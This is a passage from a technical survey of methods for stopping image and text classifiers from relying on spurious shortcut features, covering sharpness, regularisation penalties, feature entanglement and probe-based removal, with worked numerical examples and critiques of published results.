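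Their remedy is ASAM, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the example, $a$ can then move ten times as far as before and $b$ only a tenth as far, so the measured sharpness stays the same. Zou and colleagues' measure also corrects for this, because dividing the output weights by 10 makes the squared length 100 times smaller and the curvature 100 times larger.

Correcting for scale does not prevent reliance on a shortcut. For the earlier score $w\,x_2$, which uses only the background, the curvature of the loss is roughly $e^{-w}$ for large $w$, so it approaches zero even when multiplied by $w^2$.

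Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) object that sharpness correlates poorly with accuracy, including on out-of-distribution data. The rotated-digits result is a counterexample, but it covers only a four-layer network and one kind of shift. The dispute doesn't affect Springer and colleagues' account of SAM, which doesn't require the final weights to be at a flat minimum.

### Sharpness and the shortcut direction

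In the linear example with squared error, sharpness does not depend on the shortcut direction at all. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights are

$$2\,\mathbb E[xx^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

for every choice of $w_1$ and $w_2$. A classifier that uses only the shortcut is exactly as sharp as one that uses only the core feature. Multiplying by the squared length of the weight vector, as Zou and colleagues do, doesn't help, because turning the boundary changes the direction of that vector but need not change its length.

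Uniform Jacobian penalties and adversarial training act on the shortcut direction, but only as one direction among many. They can lower sensitivity to the shortcut and still increase its influence relative to the core feature. Of the methods in this section, only ASGDRO specifically discourages reliance on the shortcut, using the group labels to do so.

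## When the shortcut and the true signal are correlated in the data

A shortcut predicts the label in training, so it is usually correlated with the core feature as well. This correlation, or statistical entanglement, can misdirect a penalty even when the representation gives each feature its own separate coordinate.

### Which weight the penalty covers

Suppose the label $y$ is a number equal to the core feature $x_1$. The shortcut $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and training minimises the average squared error plus 0.1 times the square of each penalised weight.

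| Penalised weights | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Squared error in training | Squared error if the correlation becomes −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| Shortcut only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core feature only | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.023 | 0.41 |

The core feature determines the label, so without a penalty the model gives the shortcut zero weight. Penalising only the shortcut therefore changes nothing, but penalising both weights makes the model start using the shortcut. Moving a small amount $\delta$ of weight from the core feature to the shortcut lowers the penalty by about $0.2\delta$ but raises the squared error by only $0.2\delta^2$, so the total loss falls. Penalising only the core feature shifts even more weight to the shortcut. The training error stays small in every row, so it is a poor indicator of how much the model relies on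 the shortcut.

With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on both features and a correlation of $\rho$, the shortcut weight is

$$w_2=\frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

At $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut weight is 0.05 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.23 for 0.9 and 0.43 for 0.99. A heavier penalty doesn't solve the problem. At a correlation of 0.9, the shortcut weight rises to 0.31 at $\lambda\approx0.44$ and then falls, but only because the penalty shrinks both weights. The ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.9.

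### Known concepts, unknown concepts and shortcuts

In practice, people often trust some features and know little about the rest. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies penalties in this situation. Known concepts $C$, such as a bird's beak, are features that domain knowledge identifies as causes of the label $Y$. Unknown concepts $U$ also cause the label, but nobody has named or measured them. A pretrained network extracts $U$ from the image together with shortcuts $S$, such as the background colour. A final linear layer then predicts $Y$ from $C$, $U$ and $S$, with no information about which extracted features are shortcuts.

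They compared five penalties on that layer. Below, $\beta_c$ stands for the weights on known concepts and $\beta_{us}$ for those on unknown concepts and shortcuts together.

| Penalty | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| L1 (lasso) | The sum of the absolute values of $\beta_{us}$ |
| L2 (ridge) | The sum of the squares of $\beta_{us}$ |
| EYE (Expert Yielded Estimates) | $\lVert\beta_{us}\rVert_1+\sqrt{\lVert\beta_{us}\rVert_1^2+\lVert\beta_c\rVert_2^2}$ |
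| Causal | Each squared weight, divided by the probability that the feature causes the label |
| Causal-effect | Each squared weight, divided by the feature's estimated effect on the label |

The last penalty is Hong and colleagues' version of causal-effect regularisation, the method of Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023). Hong and colleagues treat the last two penalties as equivalent, since both are ridge penalties with a separate strength for each feature, and test only the causal-effect one.

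### Can ridge increase the shortcut weight?

Hong and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that L1 and EYE may fail to reduce reliance on the shortcut, and that ridge and the two causal penalties never give the shortcut a larger absolute weight than training without a penalty does.

The regression example contradicts the second part. It fits their set-up if we treat $x_1$ as an unknown concept and add a known concept that is independent of everything else. Ridge then raises the shortcut weight from 0 to 0.23.

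We can find the error in the proof by following the sum and the difference of the two weights. Without a penalty, $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1-w_2$ both equal 1. Ridge shrinks the sum to 0.95 and the difference to 0.5, because the data vary much less along the direction that separates the two features. The shortcut weight $w_2$ is half of the sum minus the difference, so it grows from 0 to 0.225. The proof correctly shows that each rotated combination shrinks, but then draws a conclusion about the original weights without rotating back. The causal penalties have a further problem, because unequal strengths on the original features don't stay separate after the rotation.

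Ridge shortens the weight vector as a whole, here from 1 to 0.76, but individual weights can grow in the process. The online chapters *Ridge Regression* and *Bias and variance tradeoff* both mention this well-known possibility.

### When a penalty removes the shortcut completely

Proposition 2 takes one feature of each kind, with $Y=\beta_cC+\beta_uU$ and $S=\delta_cC+\delta_uU$. The shortcut $S$ is an exact linear combination of the two causes, so a model can give it any weight $s$ and still fit perfectly if its weights on $C$ and $U$ are $\beta_c-\delta_cs$ and $\beta_u-\delta_us$. The penalty determines which of these perfect fits the model learns.

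When all the coefficients are positive, L1 removes the shortcut if $\delta_c+\delta_u\le1$. For ridge penalties with strengths $\lambda_c$, $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_s$, the solution of Hong and colleagues rearranges to

$$s=\frac{\lambda_c\delta_c\beta_c+\lambda_u\delta_u\beta_u}{\lambda_c\delta_c^2+\lambda_u\delta_u^2+\lambda_s}.$$

With positive coefficients, $s$ approaches zero only as the penalty on the shortcut goes to infinity. EYE's condition is more complicated and holds when $\delta_c+\delta_u=1$.

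Hong and colleagues mistakenly argue that standardising the features makes this sum equal to 1, and therefore that L1 and EYE succeed. For example, if $C$ and $U$ are independent with variance 1, then $\delta_c=0.6$ and $\delta_u=0.8$ give a shortcut with variance 1, but the sum is 1.4.

In the proof for L1 and ridge, the penalty also applies to the known concept's weight, which the set-up leaves unpenalised. Without that penalty, L1 gives the shortcut no weight as long as $\delta_u<1$, whatever $\delta_c$ is. Ridge gives the shortcut a weight of $s=\delta_u\beta_u/(1+\delta_u^2)$, which is zero only when the shortcut contains nothing of the unknown concept.

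One of their experiments supports this. They raised $\delta_u$ step by step and tested on data where the shortcut was random. The table gives the squared test error.

| Correlation of $U$ and $S$ in training | No penalty | L1 | Ridge | EYE | Causal-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
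| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

Every model fitted the training data almost perfectly, with errors of at most 0.00003. (The printed recipe adds noise to the shortcut, but with that noise a model with no training error would also have no test error, so the shortcut must have been an exact mixture.) For a perfect fit, the test error is $s^2$ times a constant shared by all methods in a row. In the last row, ridge therefore gave the shortcut about 2.5 times as much weight as training without a penalty did, so the paper's own data contradict Proposition 1.

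If $\delta_c$ is 2, $\beta_u$ has size 1 and $\delta_u$ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the formula for $s$ reproduces the ridge column to within about 3%. These values would also explain why L1 fails suddenly. At $\delta_u=1$, trading one feature's weight for the other's doesn't change the L1 penalty, so L1 leaves the shortcut weight roughly where ordinary training put it. Ridge and EYE get worse as the correlation grows, as Hong and colleagues conclude about regularisation, but L1 works perfectly until the correlation reaches a threshold.

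### Three artificial shortcuts

In their main synthetic experiment, Hong and colleagues used two known and two unknown concepts, all independent, with

$$Y=4C_1-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2 .$$

The first shortcut, $1.5C_1-0.5C_2$, depends only on known concepts, and every penalty removed it. L1 and ridge do not penalise the known concepts, so using them directly incurs a smaller penalty than using the shortcut.

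The second shortcut is $S=-\tfrac12C_2+U_1+2U_2$, which makes $Y=4C_1+S$. Only the causal-effect penalty removed it, while L1, ridge and EYE increased the model's reliance on it. Let $s$ be the fraction of this signal that the model takes from the shortcut instead of the concepts. After standardising, the L1 penalty is $3(1-s)+2.29s$, which is smallest at $s=1$, so L1 moves the whole signal to the shortcut, replacing two weights with one that has a smaller penalty. The ridge penalty is $5(1-s)^2+5.25s^2$, which is smallest at $s=0.49$, so ridge splits the signal almost evenly.

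The third shortcut is $Y$ plus random noise, and again only the causal-effect penalty worked. The other methods probably failed for a different reason this time. The concepts determine $Y$ exactly, so least squares gives a noisy copy of $Y$ no weight, and ridge at the strength they used (0.001) would raise that to only about half a percent. The heavy reliance on the shortcut that they report suggests that gradient descent hadn't converged. Early in training, the weight spreads over everything that correlates with $Y$, and the weight on the shortcut then shrinks slowly.

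Hong and colleagues also replaced the linear model with a small neural network and penalised its first layer. The penalty then failed to remove even the first shortcut, which they attribute to the network's depth. A likely mechanism is rescaling between layers, which lowers the penalty without changing the predictions.

### Digits, sentences and hospital stays

For Colored-MNIST, Hong and colleagues made colour match the label in every training image and reversed the match at test time. The MultiNLI task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first (entailment) or contradicts it. They paired negation words with contradiction in training and with entailment at test time. For both datasets, they took the known concepts from a network trained on balanced data, the shortcuts from a network trained to detect the colour or the negation, and the unknown concepts from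 a general pretrained network.

The third dataset, MIMIC-IV, contains hospital records, and the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care. Hong and colleagues generated ten shortcuts from the length of stay and made them random at test time. They counted 12 of the 19 real variables as known concepts because each had a correlation above 0.1 with the length of stay. This is a weak basis for calling them causes, since a high correlation is also what leads a model to use a shortcut.

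On Colored-MNIST, raising the strength of a suitable penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUC by nearly 0.9. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so the ranking went from almost completely wrong to almost completely right. On MultiNLI, strengths above 0.01 reduced the shortcut weights but also made the predictions worse. On the hospital data, the shortcuts were hard to remove with the penalties because they were so closely tied to the outcome.

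The success on Colored-MNIST depended heavily on the known concepts. They came from a network trained on randomly coloured digits, so they already provided an answer that barely depended on colour, and L1 and ridge did not penalise them. Exempting trusted features is itself a way to target the penalty, and it works if those features are enough for the task. On MultiNLI they apparently weren't, and the penalty suppressed useful unknown concepts along with the shortcut.

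### What causal-effect regularisation was told

The causal-effect penalty did best on the synthetic data because Hong and colleagues specified in advance which feature was the shortcut. They set its effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1 by hand, to test the penalty separately from the problem of estimating effects. Since the penalty divides by the effect, it was 1,000 times heavier on the shortcut than on any other feature. Ridge didn't single out the shortcut or penalise it as strongly.

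Estimates of a shortcut's effect are much less accurate when the shortcut is highly correlated with the true signal. Kumar and colleagues tested two estimators on shortcuts with a true effect of zero. On images of the digits 3 and 4, where rotation was the shortcut, the estimates rose from about 0 to between 0.27 and 0.31 as the share of images in which rotation matched the real causes increased to 99%. On artificial sentences, where the shortcut was correlated with an unrecorded cause of the label, the estimates reached about 0.7.

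We can put these numbers into the regression example, with an effect of 1 for the core feature and a base penalty of 0.1.

| Estimated effect of the shortcut | Core weight | Shortcut weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.0008 |
| 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 1 (ordinary ridge) | 0.73 | 0.23 |

With an estimate of 0.7, the method does hardly better than ordinary ridge.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more hopeful result that only requires the estimates to rank the features correctly, up to a constant factor. If the penalty is strong enough, a classifier that uses only the causal features then scores better on the penalised objective than the ordinary one, which also uses the shortcuts. With one causal feature and one shortcut, the causal-only classifier scores best of all. In every row of the table except the last, the estimates rank the features correctly, yet the shortcut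 keeps some weight. The theorem fixes the length of the weight vector, so the model can lower the penalty only by turning towards the core feature, whereas in the regression example it can also shrink both weights. Under a very heavy penalty, the ratio of shortcut to core weight in that example tends to 0.9 times the estimated effect.

The theorem also assumes a frozen representation with separate coordinates for each feature. For neural networks, Kumar and colleagues use a different penalty, which trains the output to change by the estimated effect when one attribute of the input changes. A wrong estimate therefore gives a wrong training target, so with an estimate of 0.31 for rotation, the classifier is trained to change its output by 0.31 when rotation changes.

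In the experiments, the method still reduced reliance on the shortcut more than the alternatives did, measured by how much the predicted probability changed when only the shortcut changed. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Accuracy averaged over majority and minority examples improved on the artificial sentences with the unrecorded cause, but on the digits it was about the same as with most other methods. On tweets, where the task was to judge sentiment and the shortcut was the author's race, accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

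### Perfect correlation

If the shortcut equals the core feature in every training example, the regression model predicts $(w_1+w_2)x_1$, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Swapping the two features leaves the training set unchanged, so no amount of such data can show which of them is the shortcut.

A uniform penalty doesn't help. Ridge gives each feature the same weight, and L1 is indifferent between all splits with nonnegative weights. (Hong and colleagues write that L1 puts everything on one feature. That is only one of the equally good solutions, but it is enough to prove that L1 can fail.)

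If only the shortcut is penalised, the single best solution puts all the weight on the core feature. This holds for any positive penalty strength because moving the weight does not reduce training accuracy, although a very weak penalty may take a long time to move it. If the penalty is applied to the core feature by mistake, it moves all the weight to the shortcut, and the training loss is the same.

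When the shortcut and the true signal are perfectly correlated, it is therefore impossible to tell from the data which one is the shortcut, but easy to remove the shortcut once somebody has identified it. Image pairs provide this information directly, while SITAR relies on an assumption instead.

### When removing a shortcut raises the error

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that even a correctly aimed penalty can do harm, for data in which the core features determine the label exactly. The models in the paper have more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

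The simplest case has two core features, a label $y=2z_1+2z_2$, and a shortcut $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so $s=1$ and $y=2$. Without the shortcut, the model learns $2z_1$ and gives $z_2$ no weight, because $z_2$ is 0 in the training example. With the shortcut, it can split the weight and learn $z_1+s$, which equals $2z_1+\alpha z_2$. The weight on $z_2$ is then $\alpha$ instead of 0, which is closer to the true weight of 2 if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, and exactly right if $\alpha=2$. An unlimited penalty on sensitivity to $s$ would remove this benefit, just as deleting $s$ does.

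The general condition follows in the same way. Let $e$ be the part of the true weights that the training data say nothing about, $b$ the corresponding part of the shortcut's own recipe, $w$ the weight the model gives the shortcut, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the core features in the test data. The error comes from $e$ without the shortcut and from $e-wb$ with it, so removing the shortcut raises the squared error exactly when

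$$w^2\,b^\top\Sigma b<2w\,b^\top\Sigma e .$$

Since $\Sigma$ differs between groups, removing the shortcut can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang also prove that removal can raise the error even when the data is balanced so that the shortcut and the label are independent, or when they depend on different core features. With two shortcuts, removing one can increase the weight on the other, from 2/3 to 1 in their example.

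They then trained small networks on 1,000 labelled examples, with and without the shortcut as an extra input. On CelebA, the task was to detect lipstick, and the extra input recorded whether the person wore earrings. On Double-MNIST, the task was to read the left of two digits, and the extra input was the label of the right digit, which matched the left in about 90% of cases.

| Group | Accuracy with shortcut | Accuracy without |
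|---|---|---|
| CelebA, everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Double-MNIST, everyone | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Digits match | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Digits differ | 53.4% | 64.1% |

Average accuracy fell by a point or less, but worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points on CelebA and 11 on Double-MNIST. That is a good trade for anyone who cares about the worst group. But the experiment removes only the extra input. The earrings are still visible in the photographs, so the second model may still be sensitive to them. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models narrowed with more training data, which leaves fewer directions unseen, as the theory predicts.

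Unlabelled data can recover much of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the shortcut to label 50,000 further examples, then trained a model without the shortcut on both those labels and the real ones. On CelebA, average accuracy returned to 83.2% and worst-group accuracy stayed at 58.7%. On Double-MNIST, average accuracy recovered fully, but accuracy on differing digits fell from 64.1% to 56.7%, evidently because the second model picked up some of the first model's reliance on the shortcut from its labels.

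### Relearning the shortcut in a new setting

Flattening also discards the shortcut's predictive information in settings where it is informative. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proposes keeping the shortcut and using unlabelled data to relearn how it relates to the label in each new setting.

On ColorMNIST, a classifier can reach 75% accuracy from shape, but one that knew the colours were reversed in the test set could reach 90% by predicting the opposite of what each colour meant in training. The method detects the reversal by provisionally labelling the test images by shape and counting how often each colour receives each label.

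These counts need a correction because the provisional labels contain mistakes. Suppose 10% of the red test digits truly have label 1. Shape assigns label 1 to 75% of those and, by mistake, to 25% of the rest, so 30% of the red digits receive it. Write $\hat Y$ for the provisional label, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ for its accuracy on the two classes. The true share is then

$$P(Y=1\mid\text{red})=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid\text{red})+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}=\frac{0.30+0.75-1}{0.75+0.75-1}=0.10 .$$

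Eastwood and colleagues draw the provisional labels at random from the predicted probabilities, which changes the accuracies but not the formula. The method then combines the evidence from shape and colour by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency. Here colour gives odds of 9 to 1 and shape 3 to 1, so the classifier follows the relearned colour rule when colour and shape disagree.

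On the reversed test set, the method scored 88.1%, compared with 70.6% for its shape-based classifier before adaptation and 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data. In theory, with enough unlabelled data, the method is guaranteed to find the best possible combination of the two features, even if the stable feature is only slightly better than chance.

The guarantee requires the shortcut and the stable feature to be independent among examples with the same label, so the provisional classifier must already be insensitive to the shortcut. Suppose it still relies slightly on colour and wrongly gives label 1 to 40% of the red digits with label 0, instead of 25%. Then 43.5% of the red digits receive label 1, and the formula returns 0.37 instead of 0.10. A classifier that is flat along the shortcut can therefore provide the labels from which the method relearns the shortcut. In one artificial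 dataset that broke the independence condition, adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, so the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, which tests recognition across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added 2.1 to 2.9 points in each style. On Camelyon17, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well once properly tuned.

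## When the shortcut and the true signal share directions in the representation

Geometric entanglement occurs when the shortcut and the core feature move a network's representation along overlapping directions, which can happen even if the two are uncorrelated in the data. For example, the same neurons might respond to a camera reflection on a skin photograph and to naturally pale skin. Collecting balanced data doesn't remove the conflict, because a classifier whose output doesn't change along the shortcut direction also can't use whatever part of the core signal lies along it.

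### What exact flatness costs

Let $u$ be the shortcut direction and $c$ the core direction, both of length one, with a cosine of $r$ between them. An example with label $y=\pm1$ has the representation

$$z=y\,c+b\,u+\varepsilon ,$$

where $b$ is the amount of the shortcut and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The core direction has one part along $u$ and another along a perpendicular direction $p$:

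$$c=r\,u+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;p .$$

A linear classifier is flat along $u$ only if its weight vector is perpendicular to $u$. The best such vector is $p$, which gives the score

$$p\cdot z=\sqrt{1-r^2}\;y+\text{noise}.$$

The shortcut no longer affects the score, but only a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the core signal remains, so accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{1-r^2})$. Accuracy is 84.1% when the two directions don't overlap, 80.7% at a cosine of 0.5, and 72.6% at a cosine of 0.8, where 0.6 of the core signal remains. If the directions coincide, accuracy is at chance.

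This loss is different from the harm caused by a badly estimated shortcut direction, since $u$ is exactly right here. The loss also depends on the noise. If the standard deviation along $p$ were 0.3 instead of 1, the flat classifier would still be 97.7% accurate at a cosine of 0.8.

### When a partial penalty is better

Suppose that the shortcut always agrees with the label in training ($b=y$) and that $r=0.8$. With squared error and a penalty of $\lambda(w\cdot u)^2$, the solution satisfies

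$$\frac{w\cdot u}{w\cdot p}=\frac{3}{1+\lambda}.$$

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy, shortcut agrees | Accuracy, shortcut absent | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 96.4% | 84.1% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 91.0% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 17 | 81.3% | 76.5% | 71.2% |
| no upper limit | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Exact flatness has the highest worst-group accuracy if the shortcut can reverse at test time, but if the shortcut merely disappears, a weight of 1.25 is best and exact flatness loses 11.5 points of accuracy without any benefit.

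If the shift can depend on the label, exact flatness becomes best at a finite shift size. In this example, the training signal along $u$ is 1.8 (0.8 from the core feature and 1 from the shortcut), so exact flatness is best once the shift can move examples by 1.8 or more. If the shortcut instead becomes random and unrelated to the label, some weight along $u$ always helps, and exact flatness is best only in the limit of unlimited variation. Anchor regression has the same property. In our example, when the random shifts have a standard deviation of 1, a penalty weight of 3.5 gives 79.5% accuracy.

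### Overlap in trained networks

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) looked for this overlap directly. They used a two-class version of FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated bird images. They added a green box to 33% of the training images from class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so the network learned to predict class 1 whenever a box was present. They then estimated the box's direction in a ResNet-18 from pairs of images with and without it.

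Images without a box varied widely along the box direction, and those showing birds of class 1 scored high. If the direction represented only the box, all these images would have about the same value. Training may have caused this overlap, since the model had to give the same answer for the box and for the features of class 1. The pairs are also imperfect because the box sometimes covers the beak, but averaging over many pairs reduces that problem.

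Deleting the direction with P-ClArC reduced accuracy on images without a box from 98.8% to 40.1%. The F1 score, averaged equally over both classes, was 28.6%, exactly the score of a classifier that predicts class 0 for every image.

The researchers found a less extreme overlap in skin photographs. Images without a camera reflection scored high along the reflection direction if they showed pale skin or white patches, which could matter for diagnosis. Dreyer and colleagues suspected a similar overlap when their latent gradient penalty lowered accuracy on clean images.

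Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, compared datasets. They find the last-layer weight most important for recognising the spurious feature and change only that weight. If $w$ is a class's weight vector and $w_j$ the chosen weight, the edited weight is

$$w_j'=(1-q)\,w_j-q\,\frac{\|w\|^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j},$$

where the rate $q$ sets the strength of the edit. The best rate was 13 for Waterbirds and 65 for CelebA, apparently in percent. Hakemi and colleagues link the higher rate to more intertwined features in CelebA, which they judged from t-SNE plots. These plots squeeze a representation into two dimensions and distort distances and angles, so they can't show how much two directions overlap. The best rate also depends on the size of the chosen weight.

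Strong edits damaged the model on MetaShift, a task of telling cats from dogs when the surroundings change between training and test. As the rate rose, the worst group switched from dogs to cats, and still higher rates ruined the classifier. This could happen even if the shortcut and the true signal shared no directions. With two weights of 1, the full edit changes the second to $-2$, so the shortcut counts as evidence against the class. If that coordinate contains only the shortcut, the weight reaches zero and the boundary is flat at $q=1/3$, and any higher rate overcorrects.

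Their experiment on digits is a more plausible case of shared features. They trained a network to separate even from odd digits and then tried to remove its ability to recognise one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3. They suspect that 3 has no features of its own because an 8 contains all of them.

### Separating the features first

One response to overlap is to learn a representation that gives the shortcut its own axis. Pal and colleagues tested how much SITAR depends on this by varying $\beta$, the weight on the autoencoder term that encourages independent coordinates with a standard spread. They kept the noise level at $\alpha=1$ and measured accuracy on ColorMNIST with reversed colours. At small $\beta$, the correlation with the label was spread over many coordinates and accuracy was about 10%, the same as with ordinary training. From $\beta=1$ upwards, colour had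 its own axis and accuracy rose towards the 75% ceiling.

SITAR can fail when coordinates mix colour and shape. Suppose that in the training data, colour has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and shape has 0.5. One coordinate contains their sum and another contains colour minus shape, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their correlations with the label are 0.78 and 0.27, so SITAR penalises the sum about eight times as heavily as the difference. A heavy penalty therefore makes a linear classifier rely mainly on the difference, which gives colour a positive weight and shape a negative one. Its accuracy is 10% when the colours are reversed.

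An autoencoder may mix the features in this way because its training favours independent coordinates. Colour and shape are correlated, since both predict the label, but their sum and difference are uncorrelated. Statistical entanglement can therefore cause geometric entanglement. In the experiment, however, the autoencoder did separate colour at $\beta=2$, perhaps because shape needs many coordinates.

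Pal and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is necessary for their method, but their sweep over $\beta$ also changed how far apart the encoder could spread its coordinates. The spread can be larger when $\beta$ is small, so noise of the same size has less effect. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread before adding the noise would show how much of the failure comes from mixing.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data can't guarantee separate axes without further assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, if two coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, they remain so after a 45° rotation. A decoder can undo the rotation and produce the same images, so the images alone don't determine which pair of axes is right.

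Locatello and colleagues also found that it seems impossible in practice to identify well-disentangled models without supervision. A longer version of their work, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

These results are consistent with SITAR's success on ColorMNIST, where the autoencoder's inductive biases happened to suit the data, but they make it hard to choose $\beta$ for a new dataset. A practitioner could look for a $\beta$ at which one coordinate correlates much more strongly with the label than the rest. This would show that a predictive feature has its own axis, but that feature could be the core one rather than the shortcut.

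### Probes that pick up the core feature

Even if the shortcut has its own axis, a probe can find the wrong direction. A probe is a classifier trained to predict from the representation whether the shortcut is present. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use core features even when the shortcut's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

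Suppose the first coordinate contains only the shortcut and the second only the core feature. Examples with the shortcut lie at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and those without it lie at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. The first coordinate alone separates the two groups, but the nearest examples are only 1 away from the boundary. Maximum-margin training, which pushes the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, chooses the direction $(1,1)$ and increases that distance to 1.41. In general, this happens if the core feature also predicts the shortcut for the examples nearest the original boundary.

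Flattening the task classifier along the probe's direction forces its weights to be proportional to $(-1,1)$, so it relies on the shortcut as strongly as on the core feature, but with the opposite sign. The examples at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ land exactly on its boundary. Flattening would make a classifier that originally used only the core feature worse and introduce a dependence on the shortcut.

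Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested iterative null-space projection, which trains a probe, deletes its direction from the representation and repeats. They started with classifiers that did not use the shortcut, so a good method should not have changed them. One task was to detect contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the shortcut. Whenever the shortcut was correlated with the label, repeated deletion reduced accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, where the shortcut was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60%.

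Stopping the method early didn't solve the problem. The task was to detect number words in artificial sentences, and the shortcut was sentence length, which matched the label in 80% of cases. In the plots, accuracy began to fall at the 27th iteration. By then, changing the length alone moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the method started.

They also tested adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe can't predict the shortcut. This reduced reliance on negation in the sentence pairs but didn't eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. The probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether removal worked. If the core feature matches the shortcut in 80% of cases, a probe can reach 80% accuracy using the core feature alone, even if the representation no longer contains the shortcut.

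None of these experiments used a sensitivity penalty. Kumar, Tan and Sharma expect other probe-based methods to fail in similar ways. The connection is direct for a linear classifier, because exact flatness along a direction has the same effect as deleting it. In most of their experiments, however, the task classifier stayed frozen while the representation changed. Training with a penalty lets the classifier adapt, which could reduce the damage. Using mean differences instead of a probe doesn't avoid the problem, as the Waterbirds counts showed earlier.

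### Shortcuts with several directions

A shortcut that changes many coordinates still has a single direction if those coordinates always move together. A shortcut is harder to handle when it has several parts that vary separately, such as the colour and texture of a lake. Suppose the original linear example has two shortcut coordinates, each equal to the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ordinary classifier is 1% accurate when both reverse. Flattening the boundary along one coordinate does not flatten it along the other, so accuracy rises to only 9%.

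Flattening every shortcut direction fixes this but may discard more of the core signal. If the directions are perpendicular to each other and have cosines $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with the core direction, the surviving fraction is

$$\sqrt{1-r_1^2-\cdots-r_k^2}.$$

Four directions, each with a cosine of 0.4, together remove as much of the signal as one with a cosine of 0.8. With ten directions at 0.3, less than a third of the signal remains, and accuracy in the equal-noise example falls to 62%.

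Bareeva and colleagues saw a steep decline of this kind. In a ten-class task using FunnyBirds images, they added ten kinds of background object to images of one class. Deleting the directions for all ten objects reduced VGG-16's accuracy on images without these objects from 91.8% to 4.6%. Accuracy fell as they deleted more directions, although inaccurate estimates of the directions may also have contributed.

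Chroma-VAE's split of the representation can also leave a second way to use the shortcut. The method runs a nearest-neighbour classifier on the core part, and Pal and colleagues report that most of its robustness disappears if logistic regression or a small neural network replaces that classifier. They attribute this to the shortcut remaining in the core part on a smaller scale. A nearest-neighbour classifier mostly ignores small differences, but a trained classifier can amplify them with large weights.

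### Shortcuts across layers

The layers of a network also contribute differently to shortcut learning. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four types of image network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut. The shortcuts were watermarks on images of everyday objects, backgrounds in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. They then measured how much each part of the network contributed to the extra error caused by the shortcut.

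In the watermark experiment, training one block on clean data and the other five on watermarked data removed at most 76% of the extra error. The earlier blocks mainly encoded the shortcut, while the later ones mainly lost core features. Where the networks encoded the shortcut also varied by dataset, and they tended to encode watermarks earlier than gender. Dreyer and colleagues applied their penalty at the last convolutional layer but left open how to choose the best layer.

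A penalty on the representation at a single layer can be enough to stop a shortcut, if it covers every direction the shortcut uses there. The blocks run in sequence, so the shortcut has to pass through the representation between any two of them.

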